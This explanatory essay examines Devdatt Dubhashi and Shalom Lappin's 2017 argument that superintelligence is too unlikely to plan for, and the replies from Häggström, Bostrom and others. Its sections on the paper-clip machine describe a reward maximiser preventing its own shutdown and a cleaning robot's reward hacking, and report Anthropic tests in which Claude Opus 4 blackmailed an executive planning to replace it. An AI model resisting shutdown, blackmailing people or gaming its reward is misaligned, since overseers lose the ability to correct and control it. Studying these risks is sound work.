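# Devdatt Dubhashi on the imagined and real dangers of AI

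## Who is Devdatt Dubhashi, and which warnings was he answering?

Devdatt Dubhashi, born in New Delhi in 1965, is a professor of computer science at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden. Most of his published work concerns algorithms, probability and machine learning. He entered the public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence with *AI Dangers* (2017), a three-page opinion article written with the computational linguist Shalom Lappin. The two argued that superintelligence, meaning a machine that far surpasses people in virtually every kind of thinking, was too unlikely and too poorly understood to plan for, and that the immediate danger was the loss of jobs to automation. They were replying to several decades of writing that had forecast such machines, particularly two recent books that warned against them, one by a colleague of Dubhashi's at Chalmers.

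### From randomized algorithms to machine learning

Dubhashi earned his doctorate at Cornell University and has held posts at the Max Planck Institute for Computer Science in Saarbrücken, the University of Aarhus and the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi. Early in his career he specialized in randomized algorithms, which make some of their choices by chance. One version of quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list, picks an element at random, splits the others into smaller and larger, and repeats the process on each part. A run of unlucky picks makes it slow, so anyone who relies on it wants to know how rare such runs are.

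Dubhashi wrote the 2009 textbook *Concentration of Measure for the Analysis of Randomized Algorithms* with Alessandro Panconesi of Sapienza University in Rome. "Concentration of measure" means that a quantity that depends on many random events, none of which has much influence alone, nearly always falls within a narrow range. For example, ten tosses of a fair coin give between 40% and 60% heads only about two times in three, but a series of a thousand tosses will miss that range less than once in a hundred million series. Under a classic bound by Wassily Hoeffding, the probability that the share of heads in n tosses differs from one half by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). Bounds of this kind hold for finite n, while the older laws of large numbers describe only what happens as n goes to infinity. Programmers can therefore use these bounds to guarantee that an algorithm's running time will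 almost always stay close to a figure computed beforehand.

In the 2000s Dubhashi wrote about wireless networks, vehicle routing and the comparison of DNA sequences, according to his publication list in Chalmers' research database, *Devdatt Dubhashi*. From about 2012 he published mainly on machine learning, including papers on finding dense clusters in networks, summarizing texts automatically and working out the senses of words. He therefore had about five years of machine learning research behind him when he wrote about superintelligence. NIAS's *Algorithms for Inferring Linguistic Phylogenies* describes his plan for a two-month fellowship at that Dutch institute in the autumn of 2015, to apply methods from genetics to the family trees of languages. He now also heads the Data Science and AI unit, according to his Chalmers staff page, *Devdatt Dubhashi*.

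In much of his recent research, Dubhashi studies why human languages have the shape they do, using small neural networks as the speakers. Number words are a convenient case. A language could have a separate word for every number, which would keep expressions short but give speakers more to remember. Or it could have a few basic words and build the rest by rule, as English does with "forty-two" (four tens and two), which makes expressions longer. Dubhashi's group presented a study of this trade-off at a cognitive science conference in 2025. In *Learning Efficient Recursive Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (Silvi, Thomas and colleagues, 2024), two artificial agents play a guessing game and learn through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. One agent gets a number and sends a message, the other guesses the number, and both earn a reward only if the guess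 is exactly right. Every so often the speaker tries a small change to its vocabulary, such as adding a digit word or removing a multiplier (a word like "ten" in English). The pair then keeps whichever version earns more reward.

The researchers began with eight awkward vocabularies. One had basic words for 1, 4, 7, 8 and 15, with 10 and 33 as multipliers. In each case the agents drifted towards systems in which expressions could not be shortened without adding words to the vocabulary, and human systems lie close to that same limit. The result is neat but narrower than the phrase "agents develop number words" suggests, because the researchers supplied the rules for combining number words, in a grammar adapted from the linguist James Hurford, and left only the vocabulary open. The final vocabularies also varied in size more than human ones, which tend to have around ten to fifteen basic words.

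A follow-up with linguists in Edinburgh examined learning. In *Evaluating the relationship between regularity and learnability in recursive numeral systems*, Silvi, Prasertsom and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on numerals from 128 human systems and several hundred artificial ones. They showed it small numbers far more often than large ones, as in ordinary speech. Regular systems had practically no advantage when they tested it on the same mix, in which 1 and 2 make up about three-quarters of the cases. The advantage appeared when they tested every number from 1 to 99 equally often. Regularity seems to help when a learner must handle numbers it has rarely seen.

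The group's other 2025 conference paper, *PACE* (Thomas, Silvi and colleagues, 2024), is about building instructions rather than numbers. One agent told another how to build shapes out of blocks, and could coin new terms for combinations that kept recurring. The instructions shrank from about ten steps to about five on average. When the researchers made the first agent always choose the shortest instructions available, it introduced new terms faster than its partner could learn them, and the building went wrong.

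Lappin, the co-author of the 2017 article, came to AI from linguistics. He directed a research centre on linguistic theory and probability at the University of Gothenburg from September 2015 to January 2023, according to King's College London's *Shalom Lappin*, and is a Fellow of the British Academy. His June 2025 book again separates imagined dangers from real problems, according to *New Book* (2025), an announcement from Queen Mary University of London, where he now teaches.

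### The warnings

The debate stems from an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, in an essay on the first "ultraintelligent machine". Such a machine would be better than people at every kind of thinking. That includes designing machines, so it could design a successor more capable than itself, which could do the same in turn. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". The process, in which an AI system improves its own design and each version is better at making the next, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. The singularity is the supposed point at which such machines far exceed human ability.

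Good described what would follow if someone built the first such machine, but left open whether anyone would. As Dubhashi and Lappin present the view, forecasters such as the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), regard superintelligence as the necessary result of progress in computing. They expect the abilities of AI to grow in a similar way to the power of computer chips, which grows exponentially according to Moore's Law. If chip power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. Kurzweil also proposed reaching superintelligence by scanning a human brain in full detail and copying its structure onto faster hardware.

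Kurzweil's tone was on the whole hopeful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the subject a darker and far more careful treatment in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage sets out the book's reasoning. Bostrom did not claim to know when superintelligence would come. He read the surveys of experts as giving human-level machine intelligence a fairly sizeable chance by the middle of the century, with superintelligence perhaps following soon after. How soon depends, in his account, on a ratio:

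growth of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. The effort changes slowly as long as human engineers supply it. Beyond what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system does most of the work of improving itself, and the effort rises with its intelligence. If the effort is proportional to intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort, the ratio of effort to difficulty stays constant and intelligence increases at a steady pace, without an explosion.

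Critics noticed this early. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more money for a technology makes it advance faster, which casts doubt on how much effort alone can do. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thought that AI research might one day hit a wall of exponentially growing complexity, which in Bostrom's terms would be a sharp rise in recalcitrance. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for having many good mental tools, so there is no single place at which to improve it, and one project could hardly leave the rest of the world behind. Brundage reports all three doubts and considers the matter unsettled, though he thinks Bostrom has shown that the possibility deserves research now.

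Besides speed, Bostrom's case rests on two theses that explain why a superintelligent machine might do harm without malice. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could pursue nothing but a trivial goal. The second is that very different final goals call for many of the same instrumental sub-goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, which a system pursues only because they help with its main goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It improves itself in order to make more of them and eventually turns all available matter, including human beings, into paper clips. The possibility of such an outcome is an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

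Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended the book, and Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, $1.5 million of which went to a centre Bostrom directed. Many newspaper pieces responded to the book by trying to debunk the fear with lists of what current AI could not do. Brundage objected that these pieces often missed the point, since Bostrom had argued that the safety problem is hard enough to justify starting on it now, even if the machines are decades away. Brundage's objection was published well over a year before Dubhashi and Lappin's article, which emphasizes the limits of current AI.

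In January 2015, a large group of scientists, technology leaders and AI researchers published an open letter entitled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". It appeared between the two books that Dubhashi and Lappin would criticize. They begin their article with the letter and do not object to it. They describe it as a call for research on the effects of AI on society, and say the media "grossly distorted and hyped" it into stories of doom. Their criticism is of writers who did warn of catastrophe.

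One of those was Olle Häggström, who worked in the same part of Sweden. He is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers who made his name in probability theory and has since written on climate science, AI and philosophy. Chalmers lists five papers that he and Dubhashi wrote together between 2003 and 2008, most of them about wireless networks. Häggström had sided with Bostrom from the start. He reviewed *Superintelligence* for the Swedish magazine *Axess* the year it came out. In *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Häggström, 2014), one of a series of blog posts that followed, he called it an important book.

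Häggström's own book, *Here Be Dragons* (2016), covers much more than AI. The philosopher Lars Bergström (2016), reviewing it for the Swedish journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, explains that the dragons are existential risks. They include asteroids, pandemics, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, global warming, engineered germs, nanotechnology and the radio messages that some astronomers send into space, since nobody knows who might answer. Häggström mainly argues that research into such dangers needs far more support. Another of the dangers is machines with intelligence at or above the human level. He thinks they may well arrive this century, and he finds it terribly naive to suppose that people could control a superintelligent one.

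Bergström was not convinced on that last point, remarking that a prisoner can be far more intelligent than the guard and still remain locked up. He also noted the book's concession that most experts consider an intelligence explosion wholly unrealistic. Häggström answered on his blog that most of these experts, in computer science, mathematics and physics, had never given the question serious thought. Dubhashi and Lappin later cited expert opinion in support of their own view, but which experts had thought about the question, and how seriously, was already in dispute.

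### The seminar and the article

In May 2016 Dubhashi and Lappin gave a joint seminar in Gothenburg titled "AI dangers: imagined and real". What is known of it comes from a blog post Häggström wrote the following February. He wrote that the two speakers spent large parts of the seminar attacking *Here Be Dragons* and *Superintelligence*, which somewhat surprised him, and that they were specifically annoyed by the idea that people might create superintelligent machines within a century or so. Häggström was hardly a neutral witness, since one of the books was his own and a sharp exchange with Dubhashi on Facebook the week before had prompted the post. He was also writing some nine months after the event. The article supports his account of the occasion and the targets, at least.

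Dubhashi and Lappin's article appeared in February 2017, under the same title as the seminar, in the opinion pages of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. Häggström describes its content as related to the seminar's, "although not quite identical". Chalmers lists it as "other text in scientific journal", separately from Dubhashi's research papers. Dubhashi and Lappin introduce their two opponents only as "a mathematician" and "a philosopher", and grant that the opponents' main argument is subtler than Kurzweil's. They then complain that both opponents' books show "a striking lack of engagement with the present state of technology in AI".

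## Why did Dubhashi and Lappin think superintelligence so unlikely?

Dubhashi and Lappin rested nearly all their doubts on what AI could and could not do when they wrote, and the technology has changed a great deal since. They did not claim that logic or physics rules out a superintelligent machine. In the conference paper *Singularities and Cognitive Computing* (June 2017), Dubhashi wrote that he knew of no convincing fundamental limit. He rejected one that other sceptics had proposed. Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, then the president and a former president of the main association of AI researchers, had suggested in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015) that an intelligence explosion conflicts with computational complexity, the theory of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Dubhashi thought the same reasoning would make self-driving cars impossible,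 since the theory classes closely related problems as intractable, yet the cars had already covered thousands of miles.

### Computing power

Dubhashi and Lappin reply to Kurzweil that Moore's Law describes the speed of chips, which will eventually run into the limits of space, time and physics. They add that faster chips don't mean AI improves at the same rate. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar argument in a 2011 essay that they cite. According to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen held that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building an equivalent from scratch.

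This was a fair objection in 2017, and the point about physics still holds. But it has mattered less than one might have expected, because developers bought far more chips instead of waiting for better ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- or fivefold every year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it grows about a thousandfold in five years, which would take twenty years under Moore's Law.

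Researchers also learned how much the extra computing buys. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing C that goes into training it:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing therefore cuts the error by about 11%. These steeply diminishing returns support Dubhashi and Lappin, since exponential growth in hardware does not bring equally fast growth in ability. But the pattern held across amounts of computing that differed more than a millionfold, so companies could plan around it. Dubhashi and Lappin had described a "misplaced analogy" between hardware and AI. Researchers had now measured a relationship between the two, but only for error at predicting text, and nobody had a formula for which abilities a given drop in error would bring.

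They also wrote that progress in AI "has not been exponential in any meaningful sense" and comes in irregular spurts. The evaluation group METR has since produced a measure that grows exponentially. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then worked out the length of task each model could complete half the time. That length rose from about two seconds for a 2019 model to about an hour for the best model of early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Real work usually requires a higher success rate, and programming is only one kind of thinking, but within programming their 2017 claim no longer holds.

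### Labels and narrow tasks

The article's central judgement is about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Its successes had come almost wholly from supervised learning, in which people label each training example with the right answer. The network that transformed image recognition in 2012 learned from 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into a thousand categories. Most of the world's data has no labels. Dubhashi and Lappin took this point from a 2015 review in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, leaders of the field. They added that each system did one narrow thing, and that none of the algorithms worked in the self-improving loop Good had imagined.

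Dubhashi and Lappin's article described AI in 2017 accurately, and other specialists saw the field in much the same way. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) opened with a remark by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that eagles and snakes have better vision than anything made in a laboratory, yet cannot build a telescope. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that researchers had "pretty much stopped" trying to mirror human thinking and were using existing inventions, according to Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines* (2018).

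It went out of date quickly. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design in which each word of a passage can draw on the other words around it. The next year OpenAI trained one on ordinary books by making it predict the next word, over and over. For a text of n words, this training pushes up the sum

log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each term is the log of the probability that the model gives to the word that actually comes next. The text itself contains the right answer at every step, so nobody has to label anything. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. The premises about labels and about narrowness thus failed together, because practice at predicting text of every kind had produced a system with many uses. Developers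 still use people's rankings of answers to make a model helpful, but these are a tiny part of what it learns from.

One reader had warned of a surprise like this in a letter that Communications of the ACM printed in March 2017 under the heading "Address the Consequences of AI in Advance". The reader was replying both to Dubhashi and Lappin and to the article just before theirs, by Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh. The reader accepted their points, including the one about Moore's Law, but held that general AI might be a single conceptual breakthrough away. The transformer appeared three months later. It was hardly the whole breakthrough, since today's systems also owe a great deal to scale and reinforcement learning. Still, the reader had found a real weakness in the argument. Dubhashi and Lappin themselves wrote that progress comes in spurts that nobody anticipates, and if so, AI's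 current limits are a poor guide to what it will be able to do in twenty years.

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) relied even more heavily on the narrowness of existing AI systems. He discussed four celebrated systems, including the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, and observed that none could do what the others did. Deep Blue could not even move the pieces on a board. He did not think it would be enough to pass each task to the right specialist program, because people routinely combine several kinds of thinking at once. He did not consider general AI impossible, but he had lived through too many waves of hype to expect it soon. Another reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that new methods would reduce the need for labelled data and lead towards software capable of self-improvement. Bundy replied that general AI "still looks distant". Abramson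 was right that the need for labelled data would fall, but she expected this to come from networks that compete with each other, and it came from predicting text.

Bundy foresaw a "zoo" of specialized machines. Companies instead sell single models that write, program, interpret images and do mathematics. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described how Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

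Bundy's other concern has held up better. He thought the danger came from machines that are too dumb and from people who trust them with tasks they can't handle. He recalled the 1983 American plan for a missile shield in space, which would have had to react within seconds, too fast for anyone to overrule a false alarm. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack. He wanted AI systems to recognize when a question is beyond their competence, a problem developers have not solved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that models invent answers partly because the usual tests give more credit for a lucky guess than for "I don't know."

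AI had no self-improvement loop in 2017, but it now has a partial one. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. It is still unclear whether such gains will compound. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim with far too little evidence to support it, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper "Against the singularity hypothesis". One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, which is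 what Bostrom meant by rising recalcitrance.

### Copying the brain

Dubhashi and Lappin took the possible routes to superintelligence from *The Technological Singularity* (2015), a short book by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. One route is Kurzweil's plan to copy a human brain. They object that a wiring diagram does not explain how a brain thinks, and they give the nematode worm as evidence. Its nervous system has just over 300 neurons and about 7,000 connections, according to the magazine Skeptic, yet biologists who had the full map could not build a computer model of it. Dubhashi and Lappin date the map to 2006, but John White and colleagues had published a nearly complete one in 1986. The earlier date strengthens their point, since biologists had been working with the map for thirty years.

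Their other example is the Human Brain Project, a billion-euro European programme. They say it "ran aground" when many leading neuroscientists revolted against its assumptions. That judgement was premature, because the project changed its management and aims and continued until 2023, though it never simulated a human brain.

The premise holds up fairly well, though brain maps have turned out to be more useful than the case of the worm suggested. In 2024 a large consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and no such map of it exists. But the failure to copy brains is weak evidence that superintelligence is unlikely. Dubhashi and Lappin themselves remark that engineers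 build jets rather than machines that fly like birds, and AI has likewise advanced without copying brains, by Allen's third route.

### The paper-clip machine

Bostrom and Häggström required a different answer, because the paper-clip argument does not depend on Moore's Law or on brain scans. Dubhashi and Lappin suggest that reinforcement learning, which Shanahan discusses, is the existing technique that fits it best. The programmer defines a reward r for each step, and the machine searches for the behaviour that makes the expected total as large as possible:

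expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

Let r be the number of paper clips made in a step. Nothing else counts towards the total, so a plan that makes more clips by stripping a city of its steel scores higher than one that spares the city. If someone switches the machine off, every later r is zero, so a capable enough planner will also score higher by preventing that. Taking the steel and preventing the shutdown are Bostrom's instrumental sub-goals.

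Dubhashi and Lappin do not dispute the reasoning, but answer that reinforcement learning was still "thoroughly primitive" for tasks more complex than games. They also complain that both books ignore current technology. This is a little unfair to Bostrom, because his opening chapter reviews the state of AI and he wanted an argument that would apply however the machine was built. He also would not have learned much about language models by studying the AI of 2014 more closely.

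"Primitive" was a reasonable word at the time. DeepMind's programs had mastered Atari games and Go, where the score is clear and a program can practise millions of times. But by June 2017 Dubhashi was describing the abilities of reinforcement learning as "even more impressive" than those of supervised learning, and he took the same game-playing programs as a sign that no task would be immune to automation. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier article, because if no task is immune, the narrowness of AI was a passing stage and AI research could be automated too.

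That October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Researchers later applied reinforcement learning to mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded a language model mainly for correct final answers, without showing it worked solutions at that stage. The model's score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it began writing longer solutions in which it went back over its own steps.

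LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had written that major progress would come from systems that combine complex reasoning with representation learning, in which a network learns which features of the data matter. Dubhashi and Lappin quoted them to show how much was missing. Much of it has since arrived. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". A computer-checked version of the proof followed a day after the models found it.

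Such a model still differs from the paper-clip machine, because it does not try to increase one running total in everything it does. But Anthropic researchers observed something like the predicted sub-goal in tests reported in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave models control of a fictional company's email, where the models could read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 wrote blackmail messages in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, so the figure does not show how often it would do this in everyday use, but nobody had told it to preserve itself.

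### What leading researchers thought

Dubhashi and Lappin wrote that the probability of the singularity was "exceedingly small", at least for the foreseeable future, and that most researchers at the forefront of AI agreed. They cited no survey. The claim was common, and Jerry Kaplan (2017) had made a similar one in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same magazine a month earlier.

The best evidence for Dubhashi and Lappin's view came from a 2016 survey by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. He asked fellows of the AI association when they expected superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Of the 80 who replied, a quarter said never and 67.5% said in more than 25 years. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not see a threat. But anyone who expected superintelligence in 2050 would also have chosen "more than 25 years", and Bostrom was talking about the middle of the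 century or later.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom had asked for probabilities instead, in 2012 and 2013. Of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, 29 replied, and their median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Dubhashi dismissed such answers as "gut feelings" and complained that the surveys mixed AI researchers with armchair philosophers. He was mistaken about the mixing, since Müller and Bostrom had reported each group separately. His objection to gut feelings is stronger, but it applies equally to his own appeal to what most researchers believed.

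In 2016, too late for the article, Katja Grace and colleagues ran a larger survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Together the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. The median respondent thought an intelligence explosion improbable, giving a 10% chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of that point, and put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Most researchers, then, regarded superintelligence as distant but not as exceedingly unlikely.

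Some researchers who doubted that superintelligence would come soon still took its risks seriously. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted research on the loss of control over AI even if the risk was very small and far off. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a collection of statements on the well-known blog Slate Star Codex, includes one from Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who expected safety to become as central to AI as containment is to nuclear fusion. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later noted that many of the AI researchers he trusted most had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying".

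When Grace's group repeated the exercise with 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the date for even odds had moved up to 2047. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But in a survey that the AI association published in March 2025, 76% of respondents still thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general AI. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026.

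The change is clearest among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, whose review Dubhashi and Lappin cited as their authority. In September 2017 Hinton was among the doubters, as Axios recalled the following year. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that month he and Bengio signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said superintelligence is closer than expected and nobody knows how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell". Bengio, who had once thought AI research might hit a wall of complexity, went on to chair the International AI Safety Report and in 2025 founded a nonprofit laboratory to develop safer systems. LeCun did not sign the statement and has long called such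 fears overblown.

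## Were they right to set the risk aside as a mere logical possibility?

People who reject Dubhashi and Lappin's doubts about the technology must still decide how much effort to devote to a danger that nobody can measure. Dubhashi and Lappin proposed that responding to any threat requires a good estimate of the risk and a good understanding of its causes. They thought climate change and CRISPR, a technique for editing DNA, met both conditions because scientists know enough to assess the dangers, sometimes with numbers, and to work out what to do. They thought superintelligence met neither condition, and they described the case for worrying about it as resting on "mere logical possibility". Its arrival would involve no contradiction, but the same is true of many other threats.

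The rule is sensible, but it does not support everything they concluded. They wrote that AI was too immature for credible risk assessment, and also that the probability of the singularity was exceedingly small. These claims conflict, because nobody can know that a risk is tiny without being able to assess it. They based the low probability on their technical premises, several of which soon turned out to be wrong. Their comparison with gene editing is also weak. They cited no assessment of its dangers, and the chance that someone will cause a catastrophe with it depends on what people invent and intend, which is hard to estimate for AI as well. Climate change is a better example, but scientists can quantify its risks only because they first studied it for decades.

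The Stockholm philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, had already examined "mere possibility arguments" in the debate about nanotechnology. He thought some of them were good. For example, if a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and puts it to his head for fun, the possibility that it is loaded is reason enough to stop, even though nothing suggests that it is. But people can invent such arguments without limit, because almost any action could lead to war through some chain of events. Hansson therefore asked whether the opposite effect is just as plausible, and whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the technology.

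The fear of superintelligence easily passes the second test, since no machine can take control unless somebody builds it. It passes the first less easily, because such a machine might also cure diseases or prevent other disasters. But those benefits are mainly an argument against banning the technology, and research into its dangers would also help to secure them.

### The safety research they praised

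Dubhashi and Lappin did approve of the approach to AI safety in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which studies accidents, meaning harm that a system's designers did not intend. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision. This is "reward hacking", or earning the reward without doing the job. The robot might also knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The other problems are how to supervise the robot when a person cannot check everything, how to let it experiment without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, and how to keep it safe on a factory floor when it learned to clean in an office.

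Researchers could study all five problems on the systems of 2016, and the paper proposes experiments. Dubhashi and Lappin liked this because it tied the concerns to real machine learning and practical engineering. Amodei and colleagues shared some of their impatience with talk of extreme scenarios, writing that it can become needlessly speculative.

However, the paper gives less support for setting the risk aside than it seems to. Amodei and his colleagues expected the problems to become more important as AI gained autonomy, and thought their work would help against both short- and long-term risks. The broken vase and the paper-clip catastrophe have the same cause, a reward that counts only one thing. Amodei and his colleagues even mentioned the problem of a machine that prevents people from shutting it down. They disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how to study the danger.

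### Häggström's reply

In his blog post of February 2017, Häggström began with what the three men agreed on at the seminar. None of them thought human intelligence came from a divine spark. It arises from physical processes, and evolution is most unlikely to have found the best possible design when it produced the human brain. Much more intelligent arrangements of matter must therefore be possible. The dispute was about whether people could build one, and he put it as a choice between two hypotheses:

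H1: Superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.

H2: Superintelligence is relatively easy, and human technology can achieve it by 2100 if progress continues unhindered.

He saw no obvious reason to favour either at the outset, and thought both should carry the same burden of proof.

He then turned to the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who stressed that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it. Häggström values the idea but thinks real disputes are rarely so lopsided. He coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for the habit of finding, in any dispute, some asymmetry that puts the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis one dislikes. At the seminar, he wrote, Dubhashi and Lappin treated a superintelligent machine like the black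 swan, so that H1 stood until somebody built one. They dismissed Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain after merely mentioning a possible complication.

To show what was wrong with this, Häggström imagined an opponent who dislikes H1 instead. The opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a reason, and the sceptics should prove that such an obstacle exists. They might show, for instance, that no algorithm could find the right design without blindly searching an astronomical number of designs. Until they do, the opponent takes H2 for granted and calls H1 a mere logical possibility. Häggström thought this position exactly as arbitrary as Dubhashi and Lappin's.

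This is a convincing criticism of the standard he describes. That standard would also be hopeless for planning, because only the arrival of the machine that people wanted to prepare for could refute H1.

This criticism is less fair to the published article. Dubhashi and Lappin gave technical reasons there, which were evidence for H1 at the time. They also limited their claim to "the foreseeable future", which Häggström took to mean about a century, though they never specified a length. If they had twenty years in mind, they could have called superintelligence exceedingly unlikely in that time without denying H2.

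H2 alone does not establish a danger either, because it does not address the machines' goals. The fuller case, which Häggström (2024) sets out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, requires that machines vastly better than people at whatever it takes to seize power are possible, that people can build them fairly soon, and that the machines may develop goals at odds with human welfare unless their makers prevent it.

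### Black holes on Facebook

The post also quotes from the Facebook discussion that prompted it, but Häggström chose the quotations, so we have only parts of Dubhashi's side. Someone asked Dubhashi whether he and Lappin had considered that H2 might deserve attention even if it was improbable, because so much was at stake. Dubhashi replied sarcastically that they also ignored "the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at CERN" (the particle physics laboratory near Geneva) and destroying the world. Häggström objected that physicists had strong arguments that this probability was small, whereas for AI there was only an "intuitive hunch".

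Dubhashi asked whether one has to consider "every possible scenario however crazy" and said other things were more pressing. A little later he said that nearly everyone accepted the logical possibility of superintelligence, but asked, "where is your evidence?" Häggström thought Dubhashi applied a double standard by demanding evidence for H2 while excusing himself from providing any for H1. A kinder reading is that Dubhashi's first question was about priorities, which people do set without calculating every probability. But to rank dangers, they still have to guess how likely each one is.

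Dubhashi's example was badly chosen, because physicists had taken the black hole risk seriously. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, first explain why any black hole made at CERN's Large Hadron Collider should vanish almost at once. They then assume this theory is wrong and ask what a lasting one would do. The Earth has survived being struck by cosmic rays with even more energy than the collider's particles. This doesn't quite prove the collider safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly straight through the planet, while a slower one from the collider might stay inside it. So they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast ones.

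The collider could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at short distances. If this strengthening ends below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth within the lifetime of the solar system. If it extends beyond about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars known to have lasted a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains.

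Häggström was right that nobody has produced an analysis like Giddings and Mangano's for AI. Researchers have no theory of intelligence as well tested as the physics they used, and no evidence comparable to old stars to check it against. Without such a theory, nobody can calculate that the danger is large either.

Dubhashi responded to the blog post at length on Facebook, writing that simplistic arguments about self-improving AI "betray a total lack of understanding of where AI currently is". Häggström quoted that sentence in the blog comments and answered that those arguments concern what might follow a future breakthrough, possibly a distant one. Allan Dafoe and Russell had defended Bostrom against Etzioni in much the same way in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

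A computer scientist in the comments put Dubhashi's point better, arguing that existing methods contained no mechanism that could plausibly lead to superintelligence, so their recent progress did not show that it was any nearer. That argument depended on the methods of the day. Häggström writes in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026) that Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, predicted that AI would mainly drive its own development in perhaps just a few years.

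### How a small probability can matter

Some arithmetic helps to answer the question that set off the Facebook exchange. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a probability p that superintelligence will kill all eight billion people this century, and that a research programme would remove one hundredth of the danger. The expected number of lives saved is

8,000,000,000 × p × 0.01

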